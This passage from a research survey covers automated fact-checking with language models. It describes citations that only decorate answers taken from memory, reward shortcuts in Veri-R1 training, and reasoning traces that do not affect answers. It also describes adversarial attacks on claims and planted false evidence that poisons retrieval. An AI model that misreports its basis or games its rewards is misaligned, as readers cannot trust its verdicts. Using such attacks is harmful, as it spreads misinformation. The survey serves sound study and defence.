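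The gap probably overstates the contribution of memory, because facts that a model knows well also tend to be well documented and so easier to find. Two of the models searched from fewer new angles on flagged claims, which could be because they remembered the facts or because the evidence was easier to find. The flags are also imperfect, since the two meaning-based measures matched human judgments on 76% and 82% of a sample. Still, a publication date does not guarantee that a model needed the evidence it found.

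### Evidence in the prompt that the model barely uses

Good evidence can have little effect if it is in the wrong part of the input. Bernardelle and colleagues placed each claim's evidence at eleven positions, from beginning to end, within filler text from Wikipedia's article on llamas. The whole input ranged from 2,048 to 16,384 tokens (words or pieces of words). Accuracy was generally highest with the evidence at either end and tended to fall as the input grew longer.

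Qwen3-8B's accuracy on ClimateFEVER was 0.79 from the claim alone, but fell to between 0.33 and 0.47, depending on the input's length, when the evidence was four fifths of the way through. The larger Qwen3-32B was much steadier, and its average accuracy stayed above its claim-only level at every position and length. Search results would be closer to the topic than an article on llamas, so the size of the effect may differ in practice. Still, a list of sources under a verdict shows only what the model received, because the same list would appear if the model had missed the decisive passage.

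### Why a citation may be decoration

If a model answers from memory and then looks for a passage to cite, it will choose one that agrees with its answer. A reader who checks the citation will find support for the answer, even though the model did not use the passage to reach it. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) measured how often this happens in general question answering. They replaced a value in the retrieved passages, usually a date, with a false one and asked the question again. The model had used the passages if it gave the false value, and had answered from memory if it repeated the original.

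Depending on the model, between 1.2% and 15.7% of the answers that could be classified came from memory. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the share rose from 1.2% for the smallest model to 13.3% for the 14-billion-parameter model, but Llama-3.1-8B had the highest share, at 15.7%. In the four models above 1.5 billion parameters, 89% to 100% of the answers from memory carried a citation, about the same as for answers from the passages, so a citation did not indicate where an answer came from.

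Abbas and colleagues also tried software that checks whether a passage supports a statement, but it distinguished the two kinds of answer no better than chance. They attribute this to models choosing citations that agree with their answers. That explanation is convincing for ordinary use but fits their own test less well, because the cited passages there contradicted the answers from memory, and a good checker should have detected the contradiction.

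Having the model rate its own evidence is no more reliable. In Pavlíček and colleagues' system, a verdict of "supported" or "refuted" stands only if the model itself rates at least one passage as agreeing with that verdict, with a confidence of 0.6 or more. A model that has already reached a verdict can rate a passage to match it. The system's checks also lowered accuracy on AVeriTeC by six points.

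### Removing and reversing the evidence

A better test is to change the evidence and see whether the verdict moves. Deng and colleagues, who delete the sentences a model has cited and ask again, measure the immediate effect as follows:

sensitivity = 1 − accuracy after the first deletion / accuracy before it

A score of 100% means none of the initially correct verdicts stayed correct after the cited sentences were deleted, which is ideal if those sentences were the only good evidence. On FEVER, Llama-3.1-8B scored 44%, GPT-4o-mini 55% and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite 75%. After four rounds of deletion, GPT-4o-mini kept about 22% of its original accuracy on FEVER, but only 1% on SciFact's scientific claims. This is consistent with the model using memory, since FEVER's claims concern popular Wikipedia pages.

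Ordinary training on FEVER raised Llama's accuracy, the usual measure of performance, from 83.1% to 96.2%. But it cut the model's sensitivity to 11%, meaning that its verdicts had become almost independent of the sentences it cited. This may be partly because Deng and colleagues left out claims labelled "not enough information", so the training never rewarded that answer. When they also trained the model to give that answer whenever the evidence was missing, sensitivity rose to 99% and accuracy was still 95.7%.

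A model can pass the deletion test without reading the evidence properly. It might have learned to decide whenever a sentence shares enough words with the claim, and to answer "not enough information" otherwise. Reversing the evidence exposes this, because the words remain while the meaning changes. The two tests together separate several cases:

| Verdict after removal | Verdict after reversal | Likely basis of the original verdict |
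|---|---|---|
| not enough information | reversed | what the evidence states |
| not enough information | unchanged | the presence of related text, whatever it states |
| unchanged | reversed | memory or wording could suffice, but evidence can override them |
| unchanged | unchanged | memory or the claim's wording |

For the windmill claim, a tester would first delete both passages, then restore them with their meaning reversed. The tester would also have to change the openings "No" and "Factually Inaccurate", or the model could keep copying the old verdict. When Abbas and colleagues made a similar mistake, forgetting to change the titles of their passages, the measured share of answers from memory roughly doubled.

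If a verdict stays the same after the evidence is reversed, the model may still have relied on the original evidence and rejected the reversed version as implausible. Qwen2.5-14B, the model behind the windmill verdict, was also in Abbas and colleagues' experiment, and in about a quarter of their cases it gave the altered value but objected that the source seemed wrong. Models also answered from memory more often when the false date was absurd. The 7-billion-parameter version did so in 4.6% of cases when the date moved by two to five years and in 16.3% when it moved by more than a century. A fairer test would use small, believable changes, such as lengthening a well-placed windmill's payback time from three years to longer than the windmill will last.

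## Adversarial evaluation of fact-checking systems

Adversarial evaluation alters inputs to find changes that make a system fail. Ordinary accuracy tests miss many failures because the test claims usually come from the same source as the training claims, so a shortcut that works on one set also works on the other. Suppose 90 of the 100 test claims that contain "never" are false. The system that refuted the Harrow Street bridge claim because of that word refutes all 100 and gets 90 right. If a tester writes 100 true claims containing "never", the same system gets every one wrong.

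An altered input is informative only if the tester knows the right verdict for it. If a change preserves the meaning, as most misspellings do, a different verdict shows that the system reacted to something irrelevant. The results also matter for security, since people who spread false claims have a reason to look for the same weaknesses.

### Builders, breakers and fixers

*The Second Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER2.0) Shared Task* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2019) describes a contest with three phases. Builders submitted systems trained on FEVER. Breakers each wrote up to 1,000 new claims meant to make those systems fail, and could test samples of 50 claims twice a day to see how each system scored. Fixers then used half of the breakers' claims to repair the systems, while the organisers kept the other half for testing.

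A breaker could have fooled the systems with ungrammatical or mislabelled claims. The organisers therefore checked the claims by hand and scored each breaker on both effect and correctness:

potency = share of claims that are correct × average over systems of (1 − FEVER score)

Before accounting for the share of claims that were correct, the teams TMLab and NbAuzDrLqg both scored just under 80%. But 85% of TMLab's claims were correct, compared with only 65% of NbAuzDrLqg's, so their final scores were 66.8% and 51.5%, respectively.

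The score for systems, resilience, is the average FEVER score on the breakers' claims, with more weight on breakers whose claims were more often correct:

| System | FEVER score on ordinary claims | Resilience |
|---|---|---|
| DOMLIN | 68.5% | 35.8% |
| CUNLP | 67.1% | 32.9% |
| UNC | 64.2% | 30.5% |
| UCLMR | 62.5% | 35.8% |
| Athene | 61.6% | 25.4% |
| GPLSI | 58.1% | 19.6% |
| Papelo | 57.4% | 37.3% |
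| Organisers' baseline | 27.5% | 11.1% |

Every system lost at least a third of its score on the breakers' adversarial claims, and the ranking changed. Papelo had the highest resilience, although it outperformed only the baseline on ordinary claims. Some of the breakers' claims were simply harder than FEVER's, so the systems' reliance on shortcuts does not explain all of the losses.

One hard type of claim required comparing dates from different Wikipedia pages. To check whether the first governor of the Indiana Territory lived to see it become a state, a system has to identify the governor as William Henry Harrison, then find that Indiana became a state in 1816 and that he died in 1841. On 24 claims of this type, the systems gave the right label only 24% of the time on average.

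The systems did even worse on SubsetNum, a set of 38 claims that required chains of comparisons between the sizes of geographic regions, getting 84% of verdicts wrong on average. Random guessing among three labels would be wrong only 67% of the time, so the systems must have favoured a particular wrong answer. This was probably "not enough information", which the attack was designed to produce from true claims. The systems seem to have relied on finding a sentence that stated the comparison instead of deriving it.

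TMLab also reworded Wikipedia sentences using vocabulary from unrelated texts. The systems labeled these nine claims correctly 43% of the time on average, but never returned a complete set of the annotated evidence with a correct label.

Only one team entered the fixing phase. Hidey, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2020), who had also competed as breakers, describe in *DeSePtion* how they repaired their system, CUNLP. They improved its search for evidence when a claim needs several pages and added hand-written rules for dates. For the phrase "3 years after 2009", for instance, the rules calculate 2012 and compare it with the date in the evidence. The system's resilience rose from 32.9% to 36.6%.

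The repairs worked unevenly on the team's own types of attack. Accuracy rose from 31% to 54% on claims with reworded dates, but stayed at 3% on claims that compare dates across pages. On other claims that needed several pages, the system found complete evidence 45% of the time, up from 29%, but its accuracy fell from 56% to 34%. Hidey and colleagues suspect that the model had learned a bias in the claims or labels. The earlier version's higher accuracy was not a sign of better checking, because its FEVER score on these claims was only 20%, which means that nearly two thirds of its correct verdicts came without complete evidence.

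### Attacks on the claim

*Adversarial Attacks Against Automated Fact-Checking* (Liu, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2025) sorts 53 published attacks by what they alter. Of these, 38 alter or generate claims, 13 alter or add evidence, and 2 create new claim-evidence pairs.

Even rewording a claim in a chatty style can make a system miss relevant evidence. In one experiment that Liu and colleagues cite, a search component found 90% of the relevant Wikipedia pages with the original claims but only 72.2% with the reworded ones. It looks up pages by the names it recognises in the claim, so its results depend on the phrasing. Another component, which compares numerical representations of the texts, dropped only from 84% to 79.6%.

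The fact-checking network KGAT, which chose the verdict, was also sensitive to style, and this was a bigger problem than search. With the first search component, KGAT's accuracy fell from 67.5% to 53.2%. When the researchers gave it the annotated evidence directly, its accuracy still fell from 69.7% to 57.3%.

Mamta and Cocarascu (2025), in *FACTEVAL*, applied 17 kinds of small change to FEVER claims and left the evidence alone. They tested BERT, which they had trained on FEVER, and three language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Some of the accuracies were:

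| Change to the claim | BERT | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.0% | 83.8% | 66.6% |
| Numbers written as words | 81.6% | 81.8% | 63.2% |
| An empty truism added at the end | 80.3% | 77.5% | 41.2% |
| Neighbouring letters swapped | 71.9% | 74.6% | 47.6% |
| Many letters replaced by similar-looking symbols | 48.7% | 43.0% | 38.2% |

The prompts for the language models in this table included six worked examples. The truism is the most revealing change because it lowered Llama's accuracy by 25 points even though it leaves every word of the claim in place and adds no information. In many of the published examples, a model changed a correct "supported" or "refuted" to "not enough information", as if it could no longer match the claim to the evidence. With a prompt to reason step by step instead of worked examples, Mistral's accuracy on unaltered claims was 81.1%, but letter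 swaps lowered it by 9 points, the same drop as with examples.

BERT's results are harder to interpret. Six mild changes, including contractions, synonyms and repeated words, each lowered its score by between 12 and 13 points. Such similar losses suggest that much of the drop came from something the altered test sets had in common, such as differences in capitalisation or spacing.

Some of the changes also altered the claim's meaning. One claim correctly stated that *No Way Out* came out in 1997, but swapping characters changed the year to 1979 and made the claim false. Llama and Gemma, the third language model, then correctly answered "refuted", but Mamta and Cocarascu count these answers as failures.

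In *AtomEval*, Cen (2026) found that when language models write the attacks, the rewritten claims are often no longer valid versions of the originals. People judged 217 of 420 rewritten claims to be invalid in this way. For example, the false claim that the film *Reign Over Me* was made in 2010 became a passage that gave the true year, 2007, so a fact-checker that accepts the passage on that point has not been fooled.

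Cen then measured how often rewrites of 400 false claims changed a fact-checker's verdict, before and after software filtered out invalid rewrites. For one style of attack, filtering lowered the success rate of Mistral 7B's rewrites from 55.8% to 33.5% and that of GPT-4's from 8.2% to 6.3%. The corrected figures are approximate because the software misses some invalid rewrites and rejects some valid ones. Even so, an uncorrected success rate can make a system look much more fragile than it is.

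### Attacks on the evidence

An attacker can also leave the claim alone and plant false evidence where the system will search. Du, Bosselut and Manning (2022), in *Synthetic Disinformation Attacks on Automated Fact Verification Systems*, tested this with articles written by a language model. They used FEVER claims whose correct label was "refuted" or "not enough information", and measured the accuracy of three systems:

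| System | Original evidence | At most one fabricated sentence | No limit on fabricated sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| CorefBERT | 73.1% | 34.8% | 28.6% |
| KGAT | 70.8% | 34.1% | 29.0% |
| MLA | 75.9% | 60.9% | 51.9% |

Replacing the fabricated sentences with random Wikipedia sentences lowered scores by only about 7 points, so the systems were reacting to the false content as well as to the loss of good evidence. Real web articles on the same subjects did little harm. With 74 million of them available to the search, CorefBERT's accuracy was still 70.4%, probably because few addressed the exact claim.

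Claims without real evidence were the most vulnerable. CorefBERT's accuracy fell from 72% to 18% on claims labelled "not enough information", and from 74% to 40% on false claims, where real evidence could contradict the fabrication. New misinformation often lacks direct counter-evidence, so it resembles the more vulnerable group.

These systems failed because they followed the evidence. A system that passes the removal and reversal tests might also do badly here, because to pass those tests, a system must change its verdict when the evidence changes. A system can resist false evidence by relying on its parametric knowledge, as DeepSeek-V3 often did, but then the sources it cites do not explain its verdict. To be both accurate and explainable, a system would need to judge how reliable each source is and include that judgment in its explanation.

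The experiment probably overstates the danger in some respects. The language model received the exact claims and copied about 20% of them into its articles. Du and colleagues also assumed that the search would find fabricated articles about the people and places in the claim. But the problem persists in more recent work. Qazi, McCrae and Nasir (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Retrieval-Based Fact-Checking*, planted false passages that made up 3.1 to 7.4% of a text collection. These passages accounted for up to 35.2% of the top search results and lowered F1 by up to 46.9% in relative terms.

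### Attacks with new pairs

Two attacks create new pairs of claim and evidence. One is the balanced test set of Schuster and colleagues, where a model cannot infer the label from the claim alone. The other uses GPT-4 to write similar pairs for CHEF, a dataset of real Chinese claims. Liu and colleagues report that the accuracy of a network specialised in Chinese fell from 86.7% on CHEF to 57.8% on the new pairs, which suggests that it had learned patterns particular to CHEF.

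GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy also fell, from 85.6% to 65.2%. If the model was not trained on CHEF, patterns in the training claims cannot explain this drop. As with Schuster and colleagues' pairs, facts stored in the model may have contradicted the invented evidence, or some of the generated pairs may have had wrong labels. The same kind of attack can therefore expose different weaknesses in different systems, and the drop in accuracy alone does not show which weakness is responsible.

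### What a published justification gives away

Liu and colleagues report that attackers can use published justifications to plan false evidence, because the justifications reveal which evidence a verdict depends on. Making explanations more faithful may increase this risk, since a justification that matches the system's real process gives attackers better information.

Withholding justifications would give only limited protection, because most of the attacks on claims need no knowledge of how the system works. The FEVER 2.0 breakers could refine their claims using only scores. Secrecy would also hurt honest users. A reader could not check the sources, a person wrongly accused of lying could not point to the mistake, and an outsider who might have recognised a planted page would not see it.

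The case for publishing the sources and reasons behind each verdict is therefore stronger than the case for hiding them. But a service does not have to publish everything. It could show readers the evidence and reasoning, give only auditors the full search records and internal scores, and limit how quickly anyone can test variations of a claim.

### Whether an explanation exposes an attack

Explanations can expose an attack that disrupts the search for evidence. One claim by Hidey and colleagues describes *Honeymoon* as a major-label record by Elizabeth Woolridge Grant, the real name of the singer Lana Del Rey. The Wikipedia page on honeymoons misled their first system. A reader who saw this page cited as evidence would immediately notice the mistake.

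Planted evidence is much harder to spot. Suppose someone publishes a false report that the Harrow Street bridge stayed open throughout 2009, and the system cites it to support the claim that the bridge never closed. The justification is grounded in the report and may also be faithful to how the model reached its verdict. A checker that compares the justification with the report would approve it, and a natural-logic proof built from the report could be valid at every step.

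People do not reliably recognise such text either. Du and colleagues showed crowdworkers five pieces of evidence at a time and asked which ones a machine had written. The workers found only 23.6% of the machine-written pieces, and fewer than half of the pieces they flagged were machine-written. The experiment did not test whether showing them a justification would have helped. But a justification that repeats a false sentence gives the reader no new reason to doubt it. It would be more useful to tell the reader who published the source, when it appeared and whether independent sources agree.

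There is little direct evidence on whether a successful attack makes a system's justification visibly worse as well as its verdict. Liu and colleagues note that researchers have rarely studied whether people can detect these attacks. *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence* (2026) points out that earlier studies of manipulated evidence measured the accuracy of verdicts but not the quality of the reasoning.

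### Defences and their limits

Liu and colleagues count existing defences against 13 of the 53 attacks: 10 of those on claims, 2 of those on evidence, and the balanced pairs. One defence, CLEVER, subtracts the prediction of a network given only the claim from that of a network given both claim and evidence. This reduces the influence of the claim's wording, and it raised BERT's accuracy on one set of adversarial claims by about 10 points. No defence has solved SubsetNum or the claims that compare dates across pages.

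Another approach is to train a system on altered claims. When Mamta and Cocarascu did this with BERT, its accuracy on claims with many letters replaced by symbols rose from 48.7% to 77.1%, while its accuracy on unaltered claims stayed at about 93%. But the same approach left accuracy on claims with swapped letters at 72%.

Mistral was harder to retrain, so Mamta and Cocarascu put altered claims into its prompt as examples instead. Its accuracy loss, relative to its original accuracy, shrank on 6 of the 20 altered test sets but grew on the other 14. For example, the loss from adding an empty truism to claims grew from 7% to 11%. Mamta and Cocarascu attribute the larger losses to noise from the extra examples.

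Qazi and colleagues propose GLAD, a filter for planted evidence that flags passages unusually similar to one another in meaning but with unusual vocabulary. It detected 70 to 86% of the false passages. On one of two datasets it recovered 73 to 80% of the lost F1, and on the other it nearly restored the original performance, with almost no loss when the collection was clean. The false passages it missed could still do harm, since a single fabricated sentence was enough to halve the accuracy of two systems in the experiment by Du and colleagues. Attackers can also change how they write once they know what a filter detects, so a detection rate measured on known attacks may not hold for later ones.

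## What larger and reasoning models change

Many of the failures described so far come from networks that are small by current standards. A larger model, or a reasoning model trained to write a long trace before it answers, could give more accurate verdicts, write better justifications, or have a decision process that is easier to inspect. Improving one of these does not guarantee improvement in the others. For example, a model that remembers more facts will get more verdicts right, but readers will have less reason to believe that the model based those verdicts on the cited evidence.

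### Accuracy on PolitiFact's claims

In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, Matthew DeVerna and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek on more than 6,000 claims that PolitiFact had checked. The models had to choose one of PolitiFact's six ratings or answer "not enough information". Standard models had a macro-F1 of only about 0.1 to 0.3 when they relied on their training alone. Reasoning helped little. Where it raised the score, the average gain was 0.06, and one of Google's reasoning models did slightly worse than its standard counterpart.

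Web search raised the score of OpenAI's GPT-4o by 0.50 and that of GPT-4o mini by 0.35, but Google's Gemini models did worse with search and almost never cited a page. DeVerna and colleagues describe the overall benefit as moderate.

The models improved by far the most when they were given summaries of PolitiFact's own articles. For each claim, they received the most similar summaries from a database of 24,451. Macro-F1 rose by 233% on average, and GPT-4o reached 0.90. DeVerna and colleagues conclude that these models are limited mainly by access to the right information, not by their ability to reason about it.

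The experiment does not support such a strong conclusion, because each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict. When a model received six summaries per claim, the matching one was among them 98% of the time, so the model could score well by finding it and copying the verdict. Deleting the verdict would not prevent this, because the summaries were also meant to focus on each article's main conclusion. Web search allows the same kind of lookup. Even without the summaries, the search version of GPT-4o linked to PolitiFact's article on the claim it was checking in 46% of its responses. As with the leaked evidence that Glockner and colleagues found, a model's success at finding existing verdicts is little evidence that it can judge a new claim.

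Sahitaj, Maab and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automated Fact-Checking of Real-World Claims*, tried to prevent lookup. They gave Llama models 17,856 PolitiFact claims with up to ten web search results each, leaving out well-known American fact-checking sites and any result that mentioned words such as "PolitiFact" or "debunk". They also merged PolitiFact's two lowest ratings, which left five labels. Accuracy was as follows:

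| Model | Without evidence | With evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | 27.3% | 32.1% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 29.3% | 33.9% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 35.6% | 38.9% |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 35.7% | 40.5% |

Larger models did better, but evidence added only three to five points, and even the best result was far from reliable. The contrast with GPT-4o's 0.90 suggests that copied verdicts account for much of the gain from the curated summaries. It does not measure that effect exactly, because the two studies used different models and labels, and short search results are poorer evidence than a summary of a journalist's investigation.

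The filter was also imperfect. One claim, from a *New York Times* editorial, was that a map circulated by Sarah Palin's political action committee had incited the shooting of the congresswoman Gabby Giffords. One search result reported that the newspaper had later issued a correction denying any such link. This page revealed the answer even though it did not come from a fact-checking site.

The newest model in either study dates from March 2025, so current models would probably score higher. But a higher score would be just as hard to interpret if the evidence still contained the verdict.

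### Chatbots on recent claims

More recent work tests chatbots as people use them. In July 2026, NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, put questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude, all with web access (*We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, 2026). The 30 questions covered 15 false stories spread by Russia, China, Iran or actors aligned with them. For each story, they asked one neutral question and one that assumed the story was true, such as why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled.

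NPR counted an answer as a success only if it challenged the falsehood at the start, analysed the premise or its sources correctly, and reached the right conclusion. The chatbots met this standard about three quarters of the time. They were also less likely than the first page of ordinary search engine results to leave a story completely unchallenged. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse than both.

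Every story in this test was false, so a chatbot that rejected every story would have scored perfectly, and the test could not measure how often a chatbot wrongly rejects true statements. Real users ask about true statements too. Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, collected 47,899 requests from early 2026 in which users of the social network X asked its chatbot, Grok, to verify a post. Where Grok gave a clear verdict, it judged 51.4% of the posts true.

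The results also depend on the claims and the language. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) found that 11 chatbots repeated false claims in the news more than 28% of the time in January 2026. NewsGuard also tested chatbots on ten false pro-China claims in English and Mandarin, and concluded that Mandarin speakers were far more likely to encounter the falsehoods.

Web search can cause errors as well as prevent them. According to Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025), the chatbots in NewsGuard's 2025 audit answered every prompt but had become more likely to repeat falsehoods about breaking news. Some mistook Russian imitations of established news outlets for the real ones. NPR found that Claude's unsuccessful answers cited state-aligned sources more often than its successful ones did.

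The British fact-checking charity Full Fact studied more ordinary questions. For Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, its staff put the same 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks, on subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. They scored the answers on five criteria:

- factuality: whether the statements are accurate and represent the evidence correctly
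- transparency: whether the answer names good sources and admits uncertainty
- timeliness: whether the information is current
- consistency: whether the answer stays materially the same over time and across different wordings
- civic responsibility: whether the answer is balanced on matters that are important to democracy

Many answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the central falsehood behind some of the more sensitive questions. But some presented outdated policies as current, and several presented rules from one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied throughout. Chatbots were clearly inconsistent in a handful of cases.

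Inconsistency is a problem for explanation as well as accuracy. If a chatbot gives opposite answers on two days when the facts have not changed, something else must have contributed, such as different search results, randomness in word choice, or a model update. A justification that discusses only the facts leaves out this cause.

Existing fact-checks help chatbots but do not guarantee a correct answer. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) describes Grok citing professional fact-checkers in some of its correct replies about war footage, but failing to recognise other manipulated material. Full Fact (2026) asked several models about fake content and false claims, and received misinformation both before and after publishing its own articles on the same material.

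### What agreement with fact-checkers measures

Thomas Renault and colleagues studied chatbots as fact-checkers on a much larger scale. In the latest version of their paper, according to Wack and Warren, they counted 1,555,275 English-language requests to Grok and Perplexity, another AI assistant on X, between February and September 2025. Three professional fact-checkers rated 188 of the posts. Grok-3's verdicts agreed with a fact-checker's 57.9% of the time, and the fact-checkers agreed with one another 59.3% of the time.

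When fact-checkers disagree about a post, no verdict can match all of them, so 100% agreement is impossible. A better benchmark is the 59.3% agreement to expect from another fact-checker, which Grok-3 roughly matched. These figures therefore do not mean that Grok-3 was wrong about 42% of the posts.

In principle, a system could exceed 59.3% by always finding the majority verdict, because it would then agree with fact-checkers more often than they agree with one another. For example, if two fact-checkers rate a post "false" and a third rates it "misleading", only one of the three possible pairs agrees (33%), while a chatbot that answers "false" agrees with two of the three people (67%).

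Similar agreement rates can also hide different kinds of error. Two fact-checkers may differ over whether a post is false or misleading, while a chatbot may call a false post true. Each case counts as one disagreement, but the chatbot's error is far worse for a reader.

The comparison has also changed with the sample. An earlier version of the paper, *@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026), analysed somewhat more requests but only 100 rated posts. In that version, agreement with fact-checkers was 54.5% for Grok and 57.7% for Perplexity, significantly below the 64.0% among the fact-checkers themselves. Versions of Grok that developers can access directly did better than the one on X, so test results for a model may not apply to the product built on it.

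Newer models still disagree with one another. Particle.news' *Study Finds Top AI Models Disagree on Two‑Thirds of Real‑World Fact Checks* summarises a May 2026 test of five systems, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, on 1,000 claims submitted by users. The systems disagreed on 672 claims, though one dissenting system was enough to count as disagreement. On about 343 claims, two systems differed by at least two steps on a four-step scale, so at least one of them must have been badly wrong, unless the claim was ambiguous.

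### Justifications from larger models

Sahitaj and colleagues also scored the quality of justifications, using TIGERScore, a language model with 13 billion parameters. It looks for errors in a text and subtracts between 0.5 and 5 points for each, so scores closer to zero are better. With five verdict labels, the average scores were:

| Model | Without evidence | With evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | −4.00 | −3.12 |
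| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | −3.42 | −2.58 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | −2.55 | −2.47 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | −2.36 | −1.69 |

Larger models wrote better justifications by this measure, but size was not the only influence. When the models were given evidence, going from 8 to 70 billion parameters within Llama 3.1 improved the score by only 0.11, while going from Llama 3.1 to Llama 3.3 at the same size improved it by 0.78.

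Sahitaj and colleagues conclude that larger models benefit more from evidence, but in their justification scores the smaller models gained more. Evidence raised the scores of the two smaller models by 0.88 and 0.84, and those of the two larger ones by 0.09 and 0.68. One possible reason is that a small model without evidence has little to write about and makes things up, while a larger one can draw on what it learned in training.

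TIGERScore has the usual weaknesses of a model judge. It also rates only the text, so a model could improve its score by writing a clearer defence of a verdict it had reached from memory.

Justifications in everyday use often give readers little to check. According to Wack and Warren, only 30.4% of Grok's answers named a source or included a link. Another 59.8% referred vaguely to reports or searches, and 9.8% gave a verdict with no evidence. A Washington University in St. Louis study cited by NPR found that even when Google's AI summaries cited sources, those sources did not support about one in nine factual statements.

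Even a correct caveat can come too late in an answer for some readers to see it. One of NPR's questions was whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment. Meta AI attributed the story to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. The story came from a video impersonating the magazine. The chatbot correctly added that it had found no official confirmation, but only in its sixth paragraph, so a reader who stopped after the first few would have missed it.

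### Rewarding a model for its evidence

Developers can also train a model to look for evidence and select it well. He, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Veri-R1*, did this with reinforcement learning, using models with 3 billion parameters. The model receives a claim, writes a plan, and may search a fixed collection of texts up to three times, reasoning about the results after each search. It then gives a verdict and lists the sentences that support it. The reward for each answer is:

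reward = verdict reward × validity weight + evidence reward + format reward

The verdict reward is 2 for the right label and 0 otherwise. The format reward is 1 if the output follows the required layout. The evidence reward compares the model's sentences with those that human annotators chose:

evidence reward = sentences in both lists / sentences in either list

The validity weight is meant to discourage lucky guesses. For a supported or refuted claim, it is 1 if the model lists all the annotated sentences, 0.5 if it lists more than half, and 0 otherwise. For a supported claim with three annotated sentences, the reward works out like this:

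| Model's answer, in the correct format | Verdict × weight | Evidence | Format | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right verdict, exactly the three sentences | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Right verdict, two of the three and one irrelevant sentence | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Wrong verdict, exactly the three sentences | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Right verdict, none of the three sentences | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

A wrong verdict with the right evidence receives a higher reward than a right verdict without any. Both parts of the evidence incentive helped. Without the evidence reward, the match with the annotators' sentences improved for about 40 training steps and then got worse. Without the validity weight, the Qwen model began to leave out necessary evidence after about 60 steps, which suggests that it had found a shortcut.

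On FEVER, which was not part of the training data, the results for Qwen2.5 were:

| Model | Right verdict | Also lists all annotated sentences | Lists exactly those sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters, before training | 62.8% | 47.2% | 19.0% |
| 3 billion, after training | 69.6% | 55.9% | 49.1% |
| 7 billion, without this training | 66.1% | 49.8% | 26.0% |
| GPT-4o | 74.3% | 60.4% | 41.1% |

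The small trained model beat GPT-4o on the strictest measure but not on the other two. Most of its 30-point gain in the last column came from learning to leave out superfluous sentences, which helps readers by giving them less to check. Its gains in the first two columns were much smaller, so it had not become 30 points better at verifying claims.

The reward also encourages the model to guess "not enough information". The validity weight is always 1 for claims with this label, so a correct guess earns 3 points even if none of the listed sentences match. On the scientific claims in SciFact, the trained Qwen model handled 90% of such claims correctly, up from 64%. For supported claims, the share with the right verdict and exactly the right evidence rose only from 2% to 11%. But on FEVER, supported and refuted claims accounted for most of the improvement.

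Veri-R1 makes the search easier to inspect. A record of the queries the model ran and the passages they returned lets an auditor see whether it ever looked for evidence against the claim. The reasoning between searches is less certain evidence of how the model reached its verdict, because the reward doesn't measure whether that text affected the verdict. For the sentences the model lists as evidence, the reward measures only whether they match the annotators' choice, not whether the model used them.

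### Right answers with idle reasoning

Whether rewards for right answers at least make the reasoning matter is the subject of an experiment by Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*. They trained Qwen2.5 with 3 billion parameters on 40 kinds of puzzle, rewarding only the final answer, and measured two properties of the traces before and after. The first is causal importance:

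causal importance = average over cut-off points k of the difference between p(k) and p(full)

Here p(k) is the probability the model assigns to its final answer after the first k tokens of the trace, and p(full) is the probability after the whole trace. If the model is 95% sure of its answer before it writes anything and stays that sure throughout, the score is close to zero. The second property, sufficiency, is whether another model reaches the same answer from the trace alone as from the trace and the question together.

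Causal importance fell on 19 of the 40 puzzles and sufficiency on 17. Both rose reliably only where training had raised accuracy by more than 50 points. On some puzzles, accuracy rose while the trace shrank to a vague plan. Yu and colleagues then trained the model to answer directly, without a trace. On the puzzles where both scores had ended up low, it did about as well as it had with reasoning.

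This is likely because rewarding a model for its answer does not train it to use its reasoning if it can find the answer another way. This matters for fact-checking because models can often judge a claim from memory, although Yu and colleagues did not test any fact-checking tasks. Veri-R1 differs in that it rewards evidence as well as the verdict, but a model that already had the verdict could search for sentences that match it and still receive the full reward.

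Yu and colleagues found two remedies. One was to train the model on a few good traces from a stronger model before reinforcement learning. On eight puzzles where both scores had been close to zero, 64 such traces raised causal importance to about 0.4 and improved accuracy. The other was to add causal importance or sufficiency to the reward, which improved the traces without lowering accuracy. A model might have gamed the sufficiency reward by copying the question into its trace, but an improvement remained after the researchers removed restatements of the question.

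### Whether scale eases the problem or moves it

On the optimistic view, explanations matter less as systems make fewer mistakes, and the explanations also get better. Larger models write justifications with fewer errors, and some find evidence in long inputs more reliably, as Bernardelle and colleagues saw with Qwen3-32B. Models that search also leave a record of their queries.

The opposing argument is that people are less likely to find the errors larger models make. A model that has stored more facts needs the evidence it cites less. In Abbas and colleagues' tests, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 answered from memory far more often than the smallest version, usually with a citation attached. Better writing may also make a wrong verdict more convincing.

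Larger models may also be less likely to decline to answer. In the Veri-R1 tests, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 handled 24% of FEVER's "not enough information" claims correctly, compared with 50% for the 3-billion-parameter version. Veri-R1 reports the same tendency in Llama, but the evidence there is mixed, because the larger Llama model had slightly higher joint accuracy on such claims in all four datasets that include them.

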